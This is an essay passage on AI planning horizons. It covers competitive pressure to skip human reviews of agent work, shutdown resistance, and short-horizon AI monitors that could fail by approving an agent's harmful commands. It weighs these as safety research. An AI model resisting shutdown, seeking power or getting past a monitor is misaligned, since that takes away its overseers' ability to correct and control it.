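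Results on checkable software tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length is 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. Models also still have weak judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. This is a reason to keep leaving hard-to-check decisions to people.

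None of these figures measures how far ahead an agent plans. A company could respond to the trend by giving agents larger pieces of work that people still check. But as agents get faster, human reviews take up a larger share of a project's time. If an agent could run all 600 migration commands in 100 minutes, ten hours of reviews would make the job take seven times as long. A competitor that skipped the reviews would finish first if nothing went wrong.

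Developers face similar pressure in training. Carlsmith expects people to want AI that optimises for goals such as a company's profits over the next year, and thinks they may well train such systems even if short-horizon ones could do the necessary safety research. A developer that trained its models on long tasks might also get models that are better at AI research, use them to improve the next generation and overtake a more cautious rival. The rival could give up some of its lead to keep horizons short, or governments could require every developer to keep them short. Both would be much easier if Barak and Edelman are right that long-term systems have only a small advantage.

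Measures against shutdown resistance face a similar objection. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that technical solutions for making agents accept shutdown impose a high "safety tax", or loss of performance. Whether that loss is justified depends on how strongly agents resist shutdown and why. The same is true of short horizons. Researchers have measured how much shallow planning reduces performance on some tasks, but not how much power-seeking it prevents.

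Developers could still keep the limits for uses where they lose less by doing so, perhaps including Carlsmith's research assistants. Barak and Edelman also suggest using short-horizon systems to monitor other AIs and protect computers against hacking. A monitor on the database job needs information about which permissions are still in force, but not a plan for the next two weeks. The company could limit the monitor's horizon even if competition led it to give the migration agent a much longer one.

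Such a monitor would have to be free of the agent's faults, or it might approve the agent's harmful commands. The company would also have to control who could change the scaffold. Carlsmith thinks someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one.
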